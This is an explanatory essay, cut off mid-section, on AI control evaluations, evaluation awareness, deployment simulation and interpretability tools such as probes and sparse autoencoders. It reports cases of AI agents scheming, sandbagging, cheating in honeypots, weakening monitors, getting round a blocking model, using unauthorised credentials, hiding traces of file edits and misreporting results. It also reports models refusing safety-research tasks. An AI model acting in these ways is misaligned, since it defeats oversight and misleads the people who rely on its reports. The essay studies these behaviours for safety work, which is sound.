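# AI control evaluations as a hedge when behavioural tests and interpretability fall short

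## What can behavioural tests, interpretability and control each tell us?

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer surrounds a model with safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it sometimes or always pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers test these safeguards with control evaluations. A red team of people or models plays the part of a misaligned model and tries to make the safeguards fail, and evaluators measure how much harm gets through. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an early statement of the idea from the nonprofit Redwood Research, asked AI companies for safety measures that work even when a powerful model deliberately tries to defeat them.

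Engineers use the word "control" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that in engineering it usually means regulating a running system to get a desired result, as a thermostat does with a boiler. AI control also allows for the possibility that the system is working against its operators.

Developers more often judge a model's safety with behavioural tests or interpretability than with control evaluations. Behavioural tests cover only what the model outputs or does. Interpretability is the study of its internal computations, and safety researchers use it to look for hidden aims or deception.

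### A coding agent with a clean record

Suppose an AI company plans to let a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on the company's own research code. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that the model Claude writes over 80% of the internal code at its developer, Anthropic. It also warns that a capable enough model could secretly undermine research by altering figures, hiding inconvenient results or misleading researchers with false leads. So the company tests the agent first, and in every test the agent completes its task, stays within its permissions and admits its mistakes.

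A record of good behaviour in tests fits an agent with the aims the company intended, but it also fits one with some other aim that behaves well because misbehaving in tests would get it retrained or withdrawn. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls the second case scheming and compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers the tracks. To an outside observer, a trader who does this well enough looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more successful.

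OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar real case. It is the safety report for a model that OpenAI also uses internally as a coding agent. In one test, a second model had just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never tried. In another test, with planted targets that the agent should not have attacked, the rates were 55.4% for Sol and zero for Astra. OpenAI warns that zero failures in such tests do not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere, and a broader exercise supports the warning. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 past internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of the 34, Astra used a credential that nobody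 had authorised it to use. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, which is very different from a secret agenda. The hypothetical agent is harder to judge than Astra because it leaves no such failures to study.

### What each method can support

A behavioural test supports a claim about what the model did under test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* sorts these tests by whether they measure capability (what a model can do) or propensity (what it tends to do). For the coding agent, a capability test might check whether it can break into a server, and a propensity test whether it would do so when stuck on a task. With enough trials, the claim can be quantitative. If the agent misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. That figure applies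 only to situations like the trials, and only if the agent treats the trials as it would treat real work.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used in earnest, threatens the second condition. The Singapore document states that models can now often tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability so that a dangerous skill goes unrecorded. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to test in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

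Interpretability supports claims about what is inside a model. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether some concept, such as deception, is present in them. Such evidence might explain why a model acts as it does, which a record of its actions often cannot. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The company knew what the agents had done but had no satisfying explanation for it. Interpretability methods are the natural way to look for one, but they are immature, and a probe may detect a pattern that has little to do with the behaviour.

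A control evaluation supports a claim about what a model could do under a given set of safeguards. Redwood Research's *AI Control* counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, and points out that evaluators can check this by measuring the model's capability to subvert the safeguards, without considering its propensity to do so. For the coding agent, the finding would be roughly that a model of this ability, with these permissions, monitoring and reviewers, would rarely succeed if it tried to do serious harm. The finding would not show whether the agent would try to, which is also why O'Brien considers evaluation awareness much less central to control evaluations than to tests of capability or propensity. The finding applies only to the conditions tested, so someone has to run the evaluation again if the company gives the agent wider permissions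 or swaps in a stronger model.

### Why good behaviour cannot rule out a hidden aim

The stock trader makes the point informally. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives it a mathematical form. Let $\theta$ stand for one hypothesis about a model's aims and $\theta'$ for another. A test $E$ exposes the model to a finite set of situations and yields some body of data $D$. Suppose the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation the test contains and different behaviour in some situation outside it. Then

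$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible } D,$$

and no rule for reading the data, however clever, can do better than chance at telling the hypotheses apart. Running the same test more often does not help, because the extra data have the same distribution under both.

A toy example in the same paper shows how easily this can happen. An agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids lava. Another has only learned to follow guardrails, and falls in when they are missing. A third tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees the dense guardrails typical of a test and a risky shortcut when it does not. All three pass the test, so the results cannot distinguish the safe agent from the fragile one that follows guardrails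 or the strategic one that saves steps.

Given its assumptions, the theorem is nearly a tautology, since a test cannot distinguish between hypotheses that agree on everything it can observe. Its importance depends on whether a model can pose this problem, and Santos-Grueiro shows that one can. He fine-tuned a small language model to comply when its input openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the same signal is only implicit. Because he trained the model to do this, the result shows that such models are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

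The argument also weakens as tests come to resemble real use. A model can behave differently in the two settings only if something it observes differs between them. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

Here $V$ is the gap between the model's behaviour in testing and in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the model's observations $Z$ carry about which setting $R$ it is in. If they carry none, the gap is zero. But guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point requires keeping this information below 0.00005 nats (the natural unit of information), compared with about 0.69 for perfect recognition of tests. Even a perfectly realistic test samples a finite number of situations, so an aim that affects behaviour in only one in a million tasks would probably go undetected in a thousand trials.

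Good behaviour can still be evidence of alignment, but its strength depends on how often a misaligned model would fail the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company starts out believing there is a 10% chance that its agent has a harmful hidden aim, and that an agent without one always passes. If an agent with such an aim would pass only half the time, a clean record lowers the 10% to about 5%. If it would always pass, the figure stays at 10% however many tests the company adds. Apollo Research similarly judged that low rates of misbehaviour in Astra were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

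### Which claims behaviour does support

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies this reasoning to law and regulation. The position paper surveys 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and finds that many call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while developers' tests can show only what a model outputs. It notes that a model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same behavioural record as one that never had it. The paper sorts claims as follows.

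| Claim about the model | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is internal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

The second row covers only the presence of a capability. An agent that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the skill or be sandbagging. Seth and Sankarapu accordingly accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability, but not for the claim that a model's catastrophic capabilities are bounded. The "yes" in the row on bias is less secure, because a model could behave specially in a bias test too. It rests on a practical judgement that the stakes are moderate and that the property can be broken into parts that outsiders can measure again. In the lower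 rows, "needed" does not mean "sufficient", since the same paper holds that interpretability cannot yet close the gap on its own.

Defenders of behavioural testing can reasonably reply that regulators of aviation and medical devices accept probabilistic bounds rather than proof. These bounds are assembled into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu answer that those fields understand their failure modes comparatively well, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which an aircraft or a medical device has to work. An AI model has no comparable limits. They say they would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without any evidence from the model's internals. That seems the right test, but it is hard to score because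 nobody can count the hidden objectives that evaluators missed.

### Control as a hedge

Seth and Sankarapu regard control and internal evidence as complements, and they argue against relying on control and no longer asking about a model's aims. Control bounds the risk if the safeguards hold, and internal evidence bounds it if the model has a certain property. Laws often concern that property, and in those cases, they argue, control evidence can supplement evidence about the property but cannot replace it.

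This is a persuasive account of what statutes demand. A regulator who asks whether the coding agent has a hidden objective can't find out from evidence that its safeguards are strong. But before the company gives the agent access to its research code, it needs to know whether serious harm is likely to follow, and it can make progress on that question without establishing what the agent's objectives are.

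Control is a hedge because it can reduce risk even when the other methods fail. In the earlier example with invented figures, if the company learns nothing from the tests, there is still a 10% chance that the agent has a harmful hidden aim. In the worst case, an agent with such an aim would certainly attempt serious harm. If the safeguards would stop nine in ten such attempts, the chance of serious harm falls to 1%, even though the company knows no more about the agent's aims. Redwood Research expects this kind of protection to matter more over time, because models that are better at recognising tests and reasoning strategically will be harder to verify as trustworthy.

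Control measures use resources whether or not the agent turns out to be misaligned. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs of misalignment, both inside the company and in the released product, and reports that monitoring the released product alone takes a significant amount of computing power. If the agent had the intended aims all along, most of that computing power went toward guarding against something that was never going to happen.

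## How far does evaluation awareness weaken behavioural tests?

Evaluation awareness distorts a behavioural test only if it changes what the model does. The term often covers three different things: recognising a test, behaving differently because of it, and mentioning it in written reasoning. A model might recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in deployment. It might also react to a test-like cue without mentioning it, in which case its written reasoning would not reveal the reaction.

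### Recognising, reacting and mentioning

Researchers usually measure recognition by asking models to sort transcripts. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The usual score for this task is the AUROC,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}),$$

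the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating $s$ than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also answered "test" too often, so a model that announces a test is not always right.

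Measuring a reaction takes a matched pair: the same task, once dressed as a test and once not. If $S$ is some safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two framings, the size of the reaction is

$$|S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|.$$

Researchers count how often a model mentions being in a test by having another model read its reasoning and flag those passages. This is easy if they can see the full reasoning, but they can't tell from the count alone whether the tested model acted on what it wrote.

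*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this kind on 37 open-weight models. Twenty-four of them sorted transcripts better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. Some of that skill came from recognising benchmark formatting rather than telling tests from real use. When prompts from real use had benchmark-style formatting and test prompts had casual formatting, one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance.

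Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing significantly changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. If models simply behaved better when they thought they were being tested, those last two framings should have had opposite effects.

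Nayan and colleagues then checked whether a model that stood out on one measure also stood out on the others. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less resistant to changes of framing ($\rho = -0.79$). They conclude that no single awareness score can stand in for safety in real use. That warning seems right, but "weakly coupled" measures may still be related. Even with 35 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed modest links. The models were also small, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, and recognition may matter more in stronger ones.

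An experiment on a single open model, QwQ-32B, more directly separates mentioning a test from reacting to it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary average, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. The written mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals, which also occurred in runs where the model mentioned no test. About half of the drop arose because the same neurons push the model towards refusal directly. So if a model behaves worse after an experimenter suppresses "awareness" by altering its activations, the cause may partly be weakened refusal rather than the model no longer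 noticing the test.

### Models that did worse in the test than at work

The usual worry is that models behave better when they notice a test. Supporting this, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness decreased it. If that were the general pattern, developers could at least treat a test score as a best case and expect real behaviour to be somewhat worse.

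Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse in six models at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared the agent's success rate in a safety test with its success rate in real decisions that turned on a comparable distinction. Infobae reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Writing the gap as

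$$G = S_{\text{use}} - S_{\text{test}},$$

the usual worry predicts a negative number. For all six models $G$ was positive, between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

The models certainly noticed the test, as their reasoning mentioned one in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of the real cases. But noticing does not seem to have been the cause. When Hsu and Arnesen stated only that the agent was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they also stated the evaluation's purpose, the success rate changed substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

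The same pattern appears in the models' own guesses about what was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, according to Infobae, compared with 46.1% of runs overall and 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that the agent reads). One plausible explanation is that an agent watching for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and thinks that the right answer is to ignore it.

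Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. The rough matching could have affected the size of the gap. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in the logs, awareness would not account for all of the 10 to 37 points. The matching matters much less for the experiment with stated aims, which changed the description of the test and compared results within the same test. The evidence that a model's idea of the test affects its score is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far test scores in general fall below real performance.

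A test that makes models look worse than they are would be safe if the error were constant, because developers could correct for it. But the gap for one model was more than three times the gap for another. The score also depends on how far a model respects warnings and how well it guesses what testers want. If the success rates above stayed fixed, a model that guessed the test's aim correctly in half its runs and guessed prompt injection in the other half would score about 42%. A successor that guessed correctly in nine runs out of ten would score about 57%, even if it treated warnings no differently. A company might well credit its safety training for this improvement.

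The same mechanism could also make a model look better than it is in a test whose purpose is obvious. Santos-Grueiro's bound limits only the size of the gap between testing and real use, so it allows errors in either direction.

### One sentence and Claude Fable 5.2

An experiment published eight days later fits the usual worry much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a honeypot, an environment that offers a chance to cheat so that testers can see whether the model takes it. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added one sentence at the top of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

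On these numbers, a tester who announced the test would have recorded about a fifth as much cheating as one who used the same environment without announcing it. Even the unannounced rate of 34% may not match the rate in real work, since a model can suspect that it is in a honeypot without being told.

peralice calls the work very tentative, the product of a couple of days. The comparison uses one environment and one added sentence, because such runs are expensive, and the sentence is both blatant and unlike anything a model would normally see. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", and peralice withdrew it after a reader's comment. The result is best taken as a sign that a strong model can react this way, and not as an estimate of how much models generally do.

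Across a wider set of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first even the few flagged runs looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its solutions seemed innocent. But the account was false, and the numbers in its code differed materially from the ones it reported. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an established benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a honeypot. peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. So a good part of its apparent honesty may have come from recognising honeypots.

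An announcement mattered here and not in the OpenAI study, perhaps only because the two experiments used different companies' models. But the sentence that peralice added also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a fair hint at the aim, and Hsu and Arnesen found that it was information about the aim that changed their results. If this hint explains the difference, the experiments agree more than they appear to from their headline numbers.

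A third case shows that announcing a grader can also make behaviour much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, which rewarded hacking and cheating. On alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, this model was no worse than the ordinary one. When the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made a grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. They trained the model to be bad, so this result can't be used to predict how released models behave, but it suggests that a model's response to noticing a grader depends on what graders rewarded during its training.

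### Where the habit comes from

There is direct evidence that ordinary training encourages models to think about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced this habit through the training of OpenAI's o3 model. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario, as when a tabletop player uses knowledge that their character could not have. This is broader than recognising a test, because a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It may also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

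The researchers looked at a stage of training aimed purely at capabilities, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in one of the tests metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model's behaviour did not reliably improve either, and in several alignment tests it misbehaved at least as often at the end of the stage as at the beginning.

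This work also exposes a weakness in counting mentions. During training, the model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them. An automatic search for "test" or "evaluation" would miss such passages. A low count is therefore ambiguous, especially after safety training. In a test of whether the model falsifies logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of the capabilities stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. These drops could be a great success, or they could mean that the model had learned to keep its reasoning about graders out of the text. OpenAI and Apollo Research were still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

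Metagaming looked rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned a test far more often, in 4.6–23.5% of real cases, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Hsu and Arnesen studied other models and picked out moments when an agent had to decide how to treat something like a warning, while the lower figures come from general traffic. If the difference is real, models suspect tests mostly at the moments that matter for safety. Since Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned tests even in real cases, some of what looks like "test behaviour" may turn up in real work too.

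### Realistic surroundings, unusual tasks

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows how realistic testers can make invented scenarios. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

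In their set-up, another model plays the user and invents the outputs of the assistant's tools. By default, it tends to produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers therefore studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, communicates with its servers, and built a close imitation. To test the imitation, they took summaries of real coding tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code, ran those tasks through it, and asked the models which transcripts were real. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

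That success did not carry over to the sabotage scenarios, which all the models tested still rated as more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible tool output, from awareness that comes from the task. Better engineering can fix the environment, but the task may still reveal the test, because many of the risks that testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. For example, a request to help weaken another model's tendency to preserve itself could reasonably be taken for a test. If the model would be just as likely to treat the same request as a test in real use, though, the evaluation would still be a fair sample of its behaviour.

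The institute found no instances of sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, while the rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Both models also often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, which gave testers little chance to see whether they would do the work honestly.

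The paper acknowledges that, despite its clean result, a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or might wait for some other trigger. The tests covered a limited set of scenarios and only one kind of harm, and evaluation awareness complicated even those. For the coding agent in the earlier example, a result like this would lower the odds of casual or frequent sabotage but leave the odds of patient, selective sabotage roughly unchanged.

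### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach reuses real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated auditors search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and graders count the known kinds. If $k$ of $N$ replies show a given kind of misbehaviour, $k/N$ is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

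This last step sets the method apart because a deployment simulation yields a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, while most safety tests yield a score that nobody can check against anything.

It also deals with much of the awareness problem, since real users wrote the prompts. The new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. The forecasts were good in some respects. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated strongly ($r = 0.91$ on a logarithmic scale) and generally agreed to within a factor of two to five.

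The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumes that the new model misbehaves as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the method would beat this baseline, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, about what chance would produce. It did better where rates had really changed, beating the baseline in 8 of 11 such categories, and this is where a developer most needs a warning. But in its worst miss, it forecast 1.7 cases of a misbehaviour known as calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

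Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. The researchers estimate that with perfectly simulated surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for chatbots, but agents are harder to simulate for because they act on files, websites and other programs that the developer has to imitate. OpenAI has a separate language model invent the tool outputs, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these outputs can reveal the simulation, and that surroundings which convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The simulations therefore need constant updating as models improve.

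The deeper limit concerns rare events. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}).$$

An invented scenario, like those of the UK institute, supplies the situation, so it estimates only the last term. A replay of ordinary traffic estimates the whole product, but only for situations that occur in the traffic. The study used 0.003% of replies as the lowest rate at which it could expect to detect a new misbehaviour. At that rate, a developer needs about 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour occurs once in ten million replies, the developer needs about 30 million replies, and the study analysed 1.3 million conversations.

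Generating more replies does not help if the situation is missing from the records, as it is when an agent gets permissions that no agent has had before. Williams and colleagues accept this and call traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks. Replay is most convincing for everyday misbehaviour, but for the rare situations that could do the most damage, developers have to rely on invented scenarios, which models recognise most easily.

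### What the tests can still support

Comparisons between models remain fairly reliable despite evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that the models which did better in the Hsu and Arnesen test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test understated all of them. The direction of an improvement is more trustworthy than its size. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer Fable 5.2 without the added sentence and 7.6 times as often with it, and a developer could honestly report either figure as progress.

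Tests also remain good at finding failures. When OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, the agents find models that use other people's credentials, remove checks that block their progress, or fabricate records to replace lost ones. Each finding shows that the model will do such a thing in some circumstances, but not how often. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, it would be rash to assume that a model fails as often in real situations as in staged ones.

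Where possible, it is better to measure how often models misbehave in real work, because there is no test for them to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. However, such counts are available only after the misbehaviour has happened, and they include only what the monitors catch.

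Developers could make their test results more informative, with modest extra effort, by reporting how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour as well as how common it is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. The report classes 43% of audit transcripts as test-aware, based on internal readouts, but by cheema's account it offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour. Awareness at that rate could be harmless or could undermine the whole audit, depending on the size of its effect. Developers could get at least a rough estimate by running the same tasks with and without a stated aim, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

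The company with the coding agent could replay its engineers' past sessions to forecast, to within a factor of perhaps five, how often the agent will overstate its results or exceed its permissions in similar work. It could also say with some confidence whether the new agent is better than the old one. It could not give a useful numerical estimate of what the agent would do on first gaining the power to edit the code that monitors it, because no past session contains that situation and a staged one would probably look like a test to the agent.

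## Is interpretability ready to fill the gap?

The company's tests could not show what its coding agent would do on first gaining the power to edit the code that monitors it. Interpretability offers another way to approach that question, because a hidden aim that has not yet affected the agent's behaviour might still leave a trace in its internal computations. Researchers became much better at reading those computations during 2026, and Anthropic now does so in its alignment audits, the investigations for hidden or harmful aims that it runs before releasing a model. The tools often produce useful leads and can help explain misbehaviour that someone has already found. They are much less useful for showing that a model has no hidden aim, which is the finding the company most wants.

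Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, surveyed the field in November to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They recommend interpretability as one of several layers of defence and warn against treating it as a guarantee. Much of the warning follows from how the main tools work.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

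$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are values that researchers fit to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Probes take very little extra compute to run because the model has already computed $h$.

Probes can also detect things that behavioural tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Standard tests did not reveal the bad behaviour, but MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations. For the coding agent, it would be worrying if the probe raised an alarm just as the agent reported success on a task it had failed, especially if the probe's training examples contained nothing similar.

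A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be the topic of deception rather than the act. A deception probe might therefore fire when the model is only reading a spy novel. Even a probe that tracks the right concept shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Fitting a probe also requires examples of what it should detect, so researchers can't fit one for an aim they haven't discovered.

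Rarity causes trouble even for an accurate probe. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses there are 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or about 9,999. That makes about 105 false alarms for each true one:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

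For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 honest responses to about 1 in 10,500.

One remedy is to use the probe as a first filter, which takes little compute, and send whatever it flags to a check that takes more. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends probes for this role. If the second check had the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which human reviewers could manage. But the mistakes may well coincide, since another model could also misclassify a passage of fiction that the probe misclassifies.

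### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, looks for recurring patterns without labelled examples. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it is active. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature for concealment is active while the agent gives an innocent account of its work, that is some evidence of deceit. The evidence is stronger if changing the feature also changes what the agent does.

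Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April, describes such a case. An early version of the model found a way to edit files without permission and arranged for the traces to disappear afterwards. A comment in its code gave a plausible technical reason for the clean-up, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote the comment. After wider investigation, Anthropic concluded that in such incidents the model was trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated goal. The features helped to show that the model was hiding something, but they did not establish its goal.

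Feature labels can also make harmless behaviour look sinister. In one training task, a bug left the model without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. Emptying them was a valid solution, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Barez and colleagues note that a label can make sense to a human reader even if the model does not use the feature that way, and that an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without capturing the computation behind them.

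A feature can also be missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, which can look the same as the feature being inactive. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file during training, another tool found signs of reasoning about a grader at about 10% of tokens, while the autoencoder showed nothing specific to graders. Anthropic trusted the other tool and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature, which is a reasonable guess.

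### Steering

Steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent recognises that it is in a test. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction $v$, which they then add to or subtract from the activations while the model works:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v.$$

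Researchers can suppress a representation inside a model to test whether it affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. If a coding agent behaved well until researchers suppressed its representation of being tested, and then began to sabotage its work, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising tests.

The result of changing a model's internal activity can be hard to interpret, as Feng and colleagues found when the neurons they suppressed turned out to promote refusal directly. Anthropic also got unexpected results. When it amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model had searched for login credentials, the model stopped and refused, apparently because the feature also represents the action as wrong. Steering the model towards the emotions "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more destructive, because it deliberated less before acting.

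*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have. A steering direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on related ones. Barez and colleagues call this a silent failure because the operator gets no sign that it has stopped working.

### Turning activations into text

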